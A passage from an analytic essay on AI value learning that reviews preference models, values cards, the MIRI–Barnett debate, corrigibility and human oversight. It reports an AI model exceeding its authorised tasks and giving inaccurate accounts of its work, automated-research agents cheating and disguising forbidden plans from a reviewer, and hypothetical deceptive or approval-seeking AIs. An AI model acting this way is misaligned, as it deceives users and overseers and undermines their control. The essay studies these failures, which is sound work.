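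Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore suggest modelling a decision in three stages. First, a person evaluates the options under each concept that matters to her, such as care, ingenuity and pay. She then tries to weigh these evaluations against one another, which may leave some options unranked. Finally, she decides. When people buy groceries, they readily trade quality against price, so the second stage gives a complete ranking and a reward function is good enough. A reward function may not be good enough to model how they choose a career.

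A designer could instead treat care and ingenuity as features of a reward function, as Abbeel and Ng did with lanes and collisions. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues see much merit in this, but object that such features cannot simply be observed. To judge whether an action was helpful, an observer has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the action served that aim. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think language models may have learned much of what these concepts mean from human text.

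People with the same ranking can also hold different types of value. Suppose three guests at a restaurant refuse the prawns. One is allergic, one thinks prawn farming is cruel, and one keeps kosher. The chef offers them prawns grown from cells, which contain the same allergen. The guest who objects to farming may accept, the allergic guest will not, and the guest who keeps kosher may want to ask a rabbi. A learner that recorded only that each guest prefers no prawns would treat all three alike.

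Tastes, moral convictions, religious rules and ambitions differ in other ways that a learner could use. Someone who dislikes prawns might eat one for £50, while someone who keeps kosher might refuse any sum. Some types of value change more with age than others, and people report some types more honestly. People have little reason to lie about whether they like window seats, but they may exaggerate their political virtue. A designer who tests an AI only on tastes in food and films therefore has little evidence about how it handles religion or politics.

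A capable enough learner might discover these types for itself, since they affect what people say and do, but its designers would face Worley's problem of how to check its answer. The argument also doesn't show that values aren't preferences. Each type could be a group of preferences with its own rules about trade-offs, and a learner would have to represent those rules.

### Sets of rankings and richer outcomes

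Defenders of preferences can answer the formal part of the criticism. They can represent Priya with a set of utility functions $U$ instead of one, and count her as preferring $A$ to $B$ only if every function in the set does:

$$A \succ B \iff u(A) > u(B) \text{ for every } u \in U.$$

Two functions are enough for her case:

| Utility function | Midwife | Midwife with £500 more | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
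| Gives more weight to care | 10 | 10.1 | 6 |
| Gives more weight to ingenuity | 6 | 6.1 | 10 |

Both functions favour the extra £500 within midwifery, but they disagree about which career is better, with or without it. They may, but need not, describe competing parts of her mind. The method works for any ranking that has gaps but no cycles, because such a ranking consists of the comparisons shared by all the complete rankings that fill its gaps consistently.

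Defenders of the view that values are preferences can handle context by describing outcomes in more detail. Tom takes a samosa when two are left on the plate but not when only one is left, so he seems to prefer a samosa to nothing and nothing to a samosa. The contradiction disappears if taking the last samosa counts as a different outcome from taking one of two. Similarly, paying Ana £20 that was promised to her can count as a different outcome from just paying her £20.

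This reply preserves most of the mathematics of preference and lets an AI act wherever the functions agree. An assistant could accept the extra £500 on Priya's behalf if she had already chosen midwifery. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend similar tools themselves, including rewards with several components. So preference theory can represent incommensurable options, but only by giving up the single utility function that most value learning methods try to infer.

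The set doesn't determine what an AI should do when its members conflict. The AI might ask Priya, wait, or help her try both jobs, but it needs a further principle to choose among these options. The set also leaves out her reasons. The learner has only the numbers in the table, not the labels "care" and "ingenuity", which are there for the reader.

Detailed outcomes have a different weakness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note, much as Mindermann and Armstrong did, that a utility function can simply reward whatever a person has done, which doesn't help predict what she will do next. To predict Tom's choices, the learner has to know that being the last samosa matters and the colour of the plate doesn't. Someone who understood that Tom doesn't want to be greedy would already know this, but that requires understanding "greedy", which is a thick concept.

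Adding context can also give an AI a bad incentive. Suppose an assistant earns 9 points on average for booking a train and 3 for comforting a grieving user. If it tries to maximize its total points across tasks, rather than only do well at each one, it gains by steering the grieving user towards train tickets. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose leaving gaps in the AI's preferences. It would rank outcomes within a given sequence of tasks but never rank one sequence against another, so it would have no reason to change what the user asked for. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to build this at scale.

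### Norms for an assistant

The third and fourth assumptions concern what the AI should aim at. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that it should meet the standards appropriate to its role, and that feedback training already works this way, whatever practitioners call it. Raters usually judge which of two replies is more helpful, truthful or harmless. A rater who finds an essay on tax law dull can still mark it as the better answer. Her choice is evidence about a standard for good answers, and need not match what she would enjoy reading.

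A general-purpose system has the role of a good assistant. If Priya asked which career to choose, a good assistant would help her find out what each involves without pretending to know which is best for her. It would let her values develop without manipulating them, and it might refuse to help her harm someone else.

The usual argument for combining people's preferences relies on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If every person follows expected utility theory and so does the AI, and the AI prefers whatever everyone prefers, then its utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs:

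$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + \dots + w_nU_n(x).$$

The theorem doesn't supply the weights, and it doesn't apply to someone like Priya, who has no single utility function. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also warn that developers may not be collecting the preferences they ought to combine. If most users said they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, a developer who only added up their answers would approve it. People negotiating a standard for such models might instead give copyright holders a veto.

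A role is a more modest target than everything a person values, but the assistant must know almost as much to fill it. Unless designers replace the role's standards with fixed rules of behaviour, the assistant has to apply concepts such as "helpful" and "manipulate", which it can't do for Priya without knowing a good deal about what she wants. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that an assistant must still learn each user's preferences. Their proposal therefore changes what the AI pursues more than what it has to understand. It also relies on people being able to agree, at least roughly, on what a good assistant does.

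### What people ask an AI to do

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) provides some evidence on this from 1,500 answers to the existing PRISM survey. The respondents were English-speaking online workers in 75 countries, though few came from the global South. The survey asked them to imagine instructing an AI how to behave and to describe in two to five sentences what it should and shouldn't do. One researcher coded every answer against a list of about fifty values, marking whether the respondent wanted each one, rejected it or had mixed feelings. A second person independently coded a tenth of the answers, and agreement between the two was moderate (kappa = 0.49).

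Only truthfulness came close to a majority, at 49%. The next most common request, for a helpful and friendly manner, came from 23%, and 18% said they did not want an AI to push opinions or be biased. Two features divided people:

| Feature | Share who mentioned it | For | Mixed | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaving like a human | 15% | 57% | 10% | 33% |
| Guardrails on content | 11% | 65% | 11% | 23% |

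Respondents who asked for truth also meant different things by it. Some wanted every side so they could judge for themselves, and others wanted the consensus of experts. A smaller group relied on processes such as peer review, and some wanted facts even if unpopular. These standards give the same answer about the boiling point of water but could conflict over a disputed vaccine. Many instructions were also conditional, for example that the AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked".

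Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale conclude that a single reward model is unlikely to capture all this. They didn't train one to test this, but the conclusion is reasonable for a model that gives each answer one score regardless of who asked and why. It is less convincing as an objection to preferences in general, because a learner that recorded context could easily represent "unless otherwise asked". The percentages also need care, because the answers averaged 40 words and so show what came to mind first. Someone who didn't mention truthfulness probably wasn't against it. The question itself also invited people to describe how the AI should adapt to different settings.

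Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked a random sample of 50 conversations between respondents and models. Twelve contained factual claims from the model, and nine of those had at least one error. In two cases, the user had chosen the reply with the most mistakes. This sample is tiny, but it shows how someone who values truth can express a preference for a false answer, and a model trained on that preference would learn to favor false answers. Asking people to state their standards avoids this problem, but the standards they give are often too vague to apply.

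### Recording what people attend to

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, try to make such standards specific. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as the criteria people use in choosing that are not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for dinner with an old friend looks for a place that is open and is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion is a value, because it reflects something she cherishes about the friendship.

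More precisely, a value in their sense is a set of such criteria that people often attend to together when making a certain kind of choice. Each of their values cards records one value, with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to. "Honesty" turns into several cards because one person attends to the limits of the evidence for what she says, while another attends to whether her words feel true to who she is. A survey that recorded "honesty" for both would not capture this difference.

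Their procedure, called moral graph elicitation, has three main steps:

1. A chatbot asks a participant what an AI should consider when it answers a particular question, such as a request for advice about an abortion. If she replies with a slogan, it asks about a meaningful choice of her own and what she paid attention to, and it turns her answers into a card.
2. Participants compare pairs of cards and judge which value is wiser for that situation. One value is wiser than another if a person who learned to choose by it would no longer need the other, perhaps because it makes clear what was important about the other or balances it with further concerns.
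3. The researchers combine these judgements into a moral graph, in which each link names a situation and leads from one card to a wiser one.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive questions. 89.1% of participants felt the process represented them well, and 89% thought the final graph was fair even if others had not judged their value the wisest. Values from women who had sought advice about abortion often ranked at the top of the graph, although the researchers had not designated anyone an expert.

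The cards can reveal agreement between people whose political positions conflict. On the abortion question, one criterion was to encourage the woman to make her own choice without imposing an agenda. Another, from the opposite side of the debate, was to help her find more experienced people in her life who could offer perspective. A single reply could do both. The two sides would still disagree about what the law should be, but a chatbot doesn't have to settle that to answer her.

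The results show that participants liked the process, but not that the cards were accurate. An interviewer that phrases people's thoughts attractively may lead them to endorse values they had not been using, much as Armstrong's questions about liposuction could create a preference. Klingefjord and colleagues also left training a model on the graph to future work, so this trial can't show whether such a model would behave better than one trained on ordinary comparisons.

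The method still uses preferences. Participants who answer "Which of these values is wiser here?" are ranking one option against another, and their answers could form a cycle. But they are ranking reasons for a particular kind of situation, and each card preserves the content of the reason. The graph can also leave some values unranked against each other. An interview with Priya might produce one card about staying with someone through a frightening night and another about working out why a bridge stands up. If participants judged neither wiser for choosing a career, the graph would contain no link between them. An assistant could then tell from the graph what to ask her about, and it would have no ranking to impose.

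## The case for doing without a theory of values

An assistant that read Priya's values cards would have to know what people mean by staying with someone through a frightening night. Language models learn such meanings from ordinary text without being told what a value is. Some critics conclude that an AI can learn values well enough without a theory of them. Others would aim AI at something simpler than human values, such as following instructions, accepting correction or meeting a few fixed standards.

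### A model that can say what is good

Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), including Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, should be more optimistic about alignment because of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that year.

Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulty with a man whose mother is trapped in a burning building. The man wishes for her to be far from the building's centre, and a genie throws her out of it. Soares used the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Both instructions leave out most of what the speaker cares about. Barnett observed that GPT-4 generally does what people intend rather than what they literally say, and gives reasonable answers to ethical questions.

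Barnett separates three things an AI might do: understand human values but lie about them or stay silent; tell anyone who asks how good an outcome is, about as reliably as an average person would; or care about those values and act on them. He claims that GPT-4 can do the second, and that MIRI had expected this to be hard. He quotes Soares, who wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". Barnett agrees that MIRI always expected advanced AI to understand values, and he doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about them.

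If Barnett is right, developers can get around Armstrong's fourth premise, because a model trained on human writing has learned how people weigh what someone says against his habits and regrets. Developers can use the model's judgements without being able to state the rule behind them. Barnett also thinks it unreasonable to demand better moral judgement than people have, since the man in the burning-building example only needed a genie that shared his own.

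### Knowing what is good and wanting it

Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligent AI to have trouble predicting people. He thought the hard part was getting values into its preferences, and that the complexity of those values made this harder. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would help only if someone could build the rest of the machine.

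Another defender of MIRI's position argued that beliefs should be easier to train than preferences because reality "bites back" against false beliefs but not against bad preferences. An AI with false beliefs about human psychology probably reasons badly about other subjects too, so its mistakes will show up. But an AI that is indifferent to human welfare can predict the economy or the movements of stars as well as one that cares.

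A critic answered that developers decide what training penalises. If half the examples reward treating people well, training penalises the model as much for treating them badly as for holding a false belief. The defender replied that such training tests only behaviour. An AI that wanted to calculate digits of pi, and believed that pleasing its developers would let it do so later, would earn the same rewards.

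A further comment put the problem in terms of simplicity. Training tends to find the simplest goal that scores well, given what the model already knows about the world. Suppose that each extra bit needed to specify a goal halves the chance that training finds it. For two goals that score equally well,

$$\frac{P(\text{human values})}{P(\text{raters' approval})} = 2^{\,K(\text{approval}\mid W)\,-\,K(\text{values}\mid W)},$$

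where $K(g \mid W)$ is the number of bits needed to pick out goal $g$ for a system with world model $W$. If human values take 60 bits and approval takes 50, training is about 1,000 times as likely to find approval. A better world model might reduce these to 30 and 20 bits, and the odds would stay the same. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But the formula shows that a model can get much better at describing human values without becoming any more likely to adopt them.

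These replies weaken Barnett's case for optimism about alignment as a whole, but they do not support the claim that a theory of values is what's missing. They mostly concern inner alignment, which such a theory would not solve.

### Good answers and a safe target

Soares made a different reply, which does concern outer alignment. He wrote that knowing to call an ambulance when Alice is in labour and the car has a flat tyre is the easy part, and that the hard part is singling out something that would still be good after a superintelligent AI had optimised for it. He doubts that ordinary people can do this directly, so a model that matched their answers would not have done it either.

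Suppose a model rates 999 of every 1,000 outcomes correctly but rates the remaining one, which is terrible, as the best imaginable. Someone who uses it to choose between ten ordinary options will encounter such a mistake about once in a hundred decisions. If an AI uses the same model, with the same accuracy, to search a million options, it will find about a thousand of these mistakes and pick one of them, because they score highest.

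One defender of MIRI compared asking GPT-4 what is good to dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers. Another commenter objected that a stranger would lack context and think too slowly, whereas a language model could be part of the AI and assess each step of its reasoning. That is an advantage, but the model would still overrate some outcomes.

Barnett's evidence came from using GPT-4, and good answers to everyday questions from any newer model would have the same limitation. A test of whether models predict human value judgements should therefore report unfamiliar cases separately. If a model agrees with people on 98% of 950 familiar questions and 60% of 50 unfamiliar ones, its overall score is still 96%. Researchers would also need to ask the unfamiliar questions in several wordings, because if people's answers change with the wording, as Armstrong expected with liposuction,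 there is no stable judgement for the model to predict. They would also need to search for terrible outcomes that the model rates highly, since a random sample would probably contain few of them.

Barnett asked for something people could do that models would not be able to do by 2028. Soares instead proposed a test in which developers would train a model only on text written up to 1990 and ask it what superintelligent machines should do. He would be impressed if it came up with indirect normativity on its own. But very few people have come up with it, so failing the test would not show that a model's moral judgement was worse than an average person's.

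Soares thinks the best answer to the complexity of values is probably to have the AI work out what careful people would conclude. He doesn't conclude that designers need a theory of values. The remaining outer alignment problem is to specify this task properly, because small flaws in how a model imitates human reflection could lead to large differences in its conclusions. He considers inner alignment the bigger problem.

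### Following instructions

An AI that follows its user's instructions as they were intended would not need a complete picture of the user's values. A commenter on *What Values May an AI Learn?* argues that this goal is easier to achieve and more likely to be the one developers choose. Working out what someone means by a sentence is simpler than working out what they would want across all possible futures, and an AI that does as it is told is easier to sell. A vague order like "green the desert" might still go badly wrong, but users can avoid giving such orders.

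The post itself explains how training could miss even this target. In its example, a chatbot has a component, the critic, that learns to predict how a human rater will reward each reply. The critic could learn to favour honesty by comparing the reply with what the AI believes, but comparing it with what the rater believes is about equally simple. Suppose the rater judges 100 replies and has a false belief about ten of the subjects. He rewards honest replies 90 times and replies that match his beliefs every time, so training favours matching his beliefs. Instruction-following has the same problem, because he also rewards replies that only appear to carry out instructions.

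Current language models don't have a separate critic trained from scratch, as the post acknowledges, and starting from human text probably helps explain why they are mostly nice. One reply adds that developers increasingly have a model judge whether an answer meets a written standard and use that judgment as the reward, which gives the trained model more information than whether a rater liked the answer. The example therefore identifies a pressure in training but doesn't show how strong it is in any real system.

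Following instructions takes some knowledge of what people want. Someone who asks for the cheapest flight to Lisbon hasn't said whether he would accept a nineteen-hour layover in Frankfurt. An AI can usually guess that he wouldn't, or ask him, and neither requires a theory of values. Asking works less well when he can't understand the options or when the way the AI presents them would determine his answer. In those cases the AI needs some account of manipulation, and what counts as manipulation depends on how he wants to be influenced.

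It is also unclear what an instruction-following AI would do if it became far more capable. *What Values May an AI Learn?* points out that helpfulness is naturally a property of actions, while a superintelligent AI may come to rank whole futures. An AI that preferred futures containing a lot of help might change people to make them easier to help.

### Accepting correction

Yudkowsky said in reply to Barnett that he would rather give a powerful AI goals like corrigibility and low impact than a language model's picture of human morality. A corrigible AI lets people correct it or shut it down. He thinks these goals are missing from the training text because people do not have them. Another commenter replied that people write about them, so a model can still learn the concepts.

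Wentworth has also argued for corrigibility as a target, because designers who get it roughly right can notice and fix their other mistakes, whereas an AI with slightly wrong values might resist correction. Like Yudkowsky, he is hopeful that corrigibility has a simple core that would be the same even if aliens were building the AI. If it does, designers could leave out everything peculiar to humans.

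Corrigibility avoids many questions about what people value. Suppose Leo has told his assistant to cancel any order for cigarettes, and later tells it to let one through. A value learner would have to decide whether the new request reflects his values or only a craving. A corrigible assistant can obey without deciding. The designers accept that Leo gets his cigarettes because they want an AI they can still control.

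But the AI must still identify Leo in its model of the world and interpret his correction as he meant it, which brings back part of the pointers problem. Corrections also help only if the person giving them can see what needs correcting. The woman who ranked photographs would not have switched off an AI that was hiding a genocide from her, even if it would have obeyed her.

### Fixed standards

In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) propose a target that does not depend on what people happen to prefer. The AI should be as competent as possible at solving the user's problem, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. It may never break a limit to get a better result, and it should refuse if it can't help without breaking one.

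Their main reason is that many common preferences are bad. They cite UNICEF estimates that about 80% of children aged 2 to 14 experience violent discipline in a given month, and that about 30% of adults think physical punishment is necessary. In some places, an AI that adopted local preferences would recommend hitting children. The proposed standards can be checked without counting opinions. Evaluators can compare an AI's forecasts with what happened, its advice with the results, and its stated confidence with its internal probabilities.

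Kazeev and Phan distinguish a good result from an honest one. An AI trained only on medical outcomes might learn to exaggerate how well a drug works, because patients who are confident in a drug keep taking it. Their rule forbids this even when the lie would make the patient healthier.

Kazeev and Phan accept that the standards do not define what competence should achieve. They would measure it against the user's goal, and they treat the choice of goal as a legitimate question of values. Educational advice, for example, could aim at earnings, autonomy or a more cohesive society. An adviser could tell Priya the truth about midwifery and engineering, break no laws, and still not know what a good choice would be for her. The AI also has to fill in what people leave unsaid. If a user asks whether a contract is enforceable, it must use his location or language, or ask him, to work out which country's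 law applies.

The argument for the standards also includes a position on human values. Kazeev and Phan say that people aspire to honest and accurate AI but reward flattery in the moment, and that AI should follow the aspiration. This favors one of Armstrong's links, stated values, over another, revealed preference. That choice is sensible for accuracy but would be riskier as a general rule, because the woman whose church taught her that dancing was sinful also aspires to something she doesn't do.

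Kazeev and Phan also argue that accuracy, honesty and predictable rules help people achieve almost any goal. This argument works well for accuracy but less well for lawfulness, since a corrupt official may do best where others obey the law and he does not. They acknowledge that honesty and lawfulness are not guaranteed to serve every goal, so they make both fixed limits.

### Ten failures reduced without a theory

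Automated research now provides some evidence about how much developers can achieve without a theory of values. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small open models. The ten included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong), privacy violations and power seeking.

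Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method and applied it for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program then scored the trained model on three to five safety benchmarks. The score for each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}.$$

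A model that went from 60% to 80% would have closed half the gap. The overall result was the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero, so an agent had to improve the model on every benchmark to succeed. The rules also banned training on benchmark data or a stronger model's output, and disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general ability.

For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods Chen and colleagues chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight human researchers proposed methods for seven of the failures, and the agents' best methods beat the best human ones on all seven, typically after about six hours of search. That comparison favours the agents because the humans could not revise their ideas after seeing results, and because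 the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. After training on about 2,400 examples, this early version scored 65% on an audit of the same ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model.

None of the methods that Chen and colleagues describe in their main text uses a theory of values. Of the methods for reducing sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own answers in which it had not given in to the user. Of the methods for reducing power seeking, 95% trained the model to prefer one response to another. To counter jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards), the agents combined safety training with edits to the part of the model's internal activity that controls refusal.

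The people who built the benchmarks supplied the knowledge about values. They had to decide when revealing personal information is wrong before an agent could train a model not to do it. They made such decisions case by case, as people do in ordinary life. Using a variety of benchmarks seems to have mattered, since optimising for a single one did not produce improvements that generalised. This is good evidence that developers can fix a failure without a theory of values once they can recognise and measure it. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to such failures, and they did not test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

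### A model that exceeded its authority

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model went beyond the tasks users had authorised without checking with them, and in some tests gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model also sometimes relied on external tools when doing so was unsafe.

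The same model had become less likely to give up on difficult tasks. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes Jain as finding it hard to balance persistence against staying within bounds. Suppose a man asks an agent to get him a refund for a cancelled flight, and the agent could find the booking by opening his email. If $p$ is the chance that he would object, $L$ the harm if he does and $c$ the cost of interrupting him, the agent should ask whenever

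$$p > \frac{c}{L}.$$

If searching a user's email against his wishes is $L = 50$ times as bad as interrupting him to ask, the agent should ask when the probability $p$ that he would mind is greater than $1/L$, or 2%. The agent needs to know something about people to estimate $p$, and somebody has to choose $L$. But a cautious developer can set $L$ high without a theory of values and accept more interruptions.

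An agent that opened the email without asking could have done so for at least three reasons, which call for different remedies:

| What went wrong | What a test would find | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| It misjudged what he had allowed | It predicts that he would not mind | Better knowledge of users |
| Training rewarded finishing the task more than staying within bounds | It predicts that he would mind, and opening the email scores well in training | A better objective |
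| Training rewarded staying within bounds, but the model learned a different goal | It predicts that he would mind, and opening the email scores badly in training | Progress on inner alignment |

The press reports do not say which of these applies to Astra, and OpenAI still planned to investigate the cause. Astra's inaccurate reports of its work make simple ignorance of users' wishes a less complete explanation, although a model can also misreport its work by mistake. The case in the middle row would be a failure of outer alignment, but preventing it would not require a theory of values, because OpenAI already knew that it wanted the model to stay within its authority.

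Chen and colleagues have clearer evidence of agents that knew a rule and broke it. They confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts by their automated researchers. In eight of these, the agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the reviewing program would approve it. To attempt this, the agent needed some idea of what the program would reject.

Even with a perfect diagnosis, OpenAI would have had to decide how much overstepping was too much. LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that the useful question about any system is whether it is aligned enough, for whom and with what downsides. A theory of the structure of values could help describe the downsides for different people, but it wouldn't determine who should bear them.

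### The people who do the supervising

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, agree that alignment needs a better understanding of human beings, though for a different reason from Armstrong's. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, point out that training depends on human judgement at every stage. People select the data, compare answers, audit the finished system and watch it work. They identify five limits on this supervision:

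- People's judgements are biased and depend on context.
- Their values differ and conflict.
- They have limited attention and time.
- They are poor at reasoning about what would have happened otherwise.
- They can't verify work that exceeds their expertise.

Only the first two overlap much with the study of what people value. The others would remain even if everyone had simple, identical values. For example, if an agent takes 10,000 steps a day and a person needs a minute to check each one, she can check fewer than 5% of them in eight hours, no matter how well anyone understands what she wants.

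*The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) models part of this mathematically. It treats human feedback as a channel of limited capacity, since people lose information when they form a judgement and again when they express it. Once a model has extracted the useful signal, further optimisation fits it to quirks of the feedback, which is how the paper explains sycophancy. The paper also finds that more complex values require better feedback, so the structure of values matters, but as one quantity among several. It recommends measuring the channel's capacity and using it for the judgements that matter most.

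This research programme would help developers whichever target they chose, because getting an AI to follow instructions or fixed standards also requires supervisors. It also has an advantage over a general theory of values, because experiments can show whether a new way of checking an agent's work catches more errors. Voudouris and colleagues want to strengthen human supervision so that it stays reliable as AI surpasses unaided human expertise, but it is much harder to check whether they have succeeded when nobody independently knows the right answer.

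### Where testing stops

*What Values May an AI Learn?* uses the term "distributional leap" for the move from situations where developers can test an AI safely to situations where it could take control. Developers can't learn from a failed test in the second kind of situation, because the failure would be the disaster. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes a related problem in alignment research. Researchers measure alignment through proxies such as honesty tests, and when a question is hard to supervise, human approval of an answer doesn't show that it is correct. An overconfident safety assessment could therefore lead a company to deploy a misaligned AI before anyone noticed the error.

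Good behaviour in current models does not show that this problem is solved. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which began as a document for colleagues at Anthropic, describes most current language models as pretty well aligned but still defends the claim in its title. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, said in an October 2025 talk, *Bringing More Expertise to Bear on Alignment*, that alignment might be a security problem, in which developers face an adversary, or a search for kinds of training that settle into good behaviour. He does not know which. An AI that behaves well in varied tests has a fair chance of continuing to do so if alignment is a search, but passing the tests is weak evidence if it is a security problem, because an adversary would pass them too.

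To prepare for failures that have no benchmark yet, Chen and colleagues suggest training a program on the history of earlier models to forecast how the next generation will go wrong. This method needs no theory of values, but it relies on the next generation's failures resembling earlier ones, and the first AI capable of taking control would have no close precedent.

With a theory of values, designers might know in advance which kinds of evidence about a person will start to conflict, and could decide what the AI should do before it faced the choice. Suppose a company has tested an assistant on thousands of complaints about dull jobs, and it has always helped people find better ones. The tests would not show whether the assistant valued people's satisfaction or their freedom to choose, since better jobs provided both. The difference would matter once the assistant could make a pill that left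 people content with dull jobs. With a theory that separated the two values, the company would know what to investigate beforehand, though it would still need a way to find out which one the assistant had learned.
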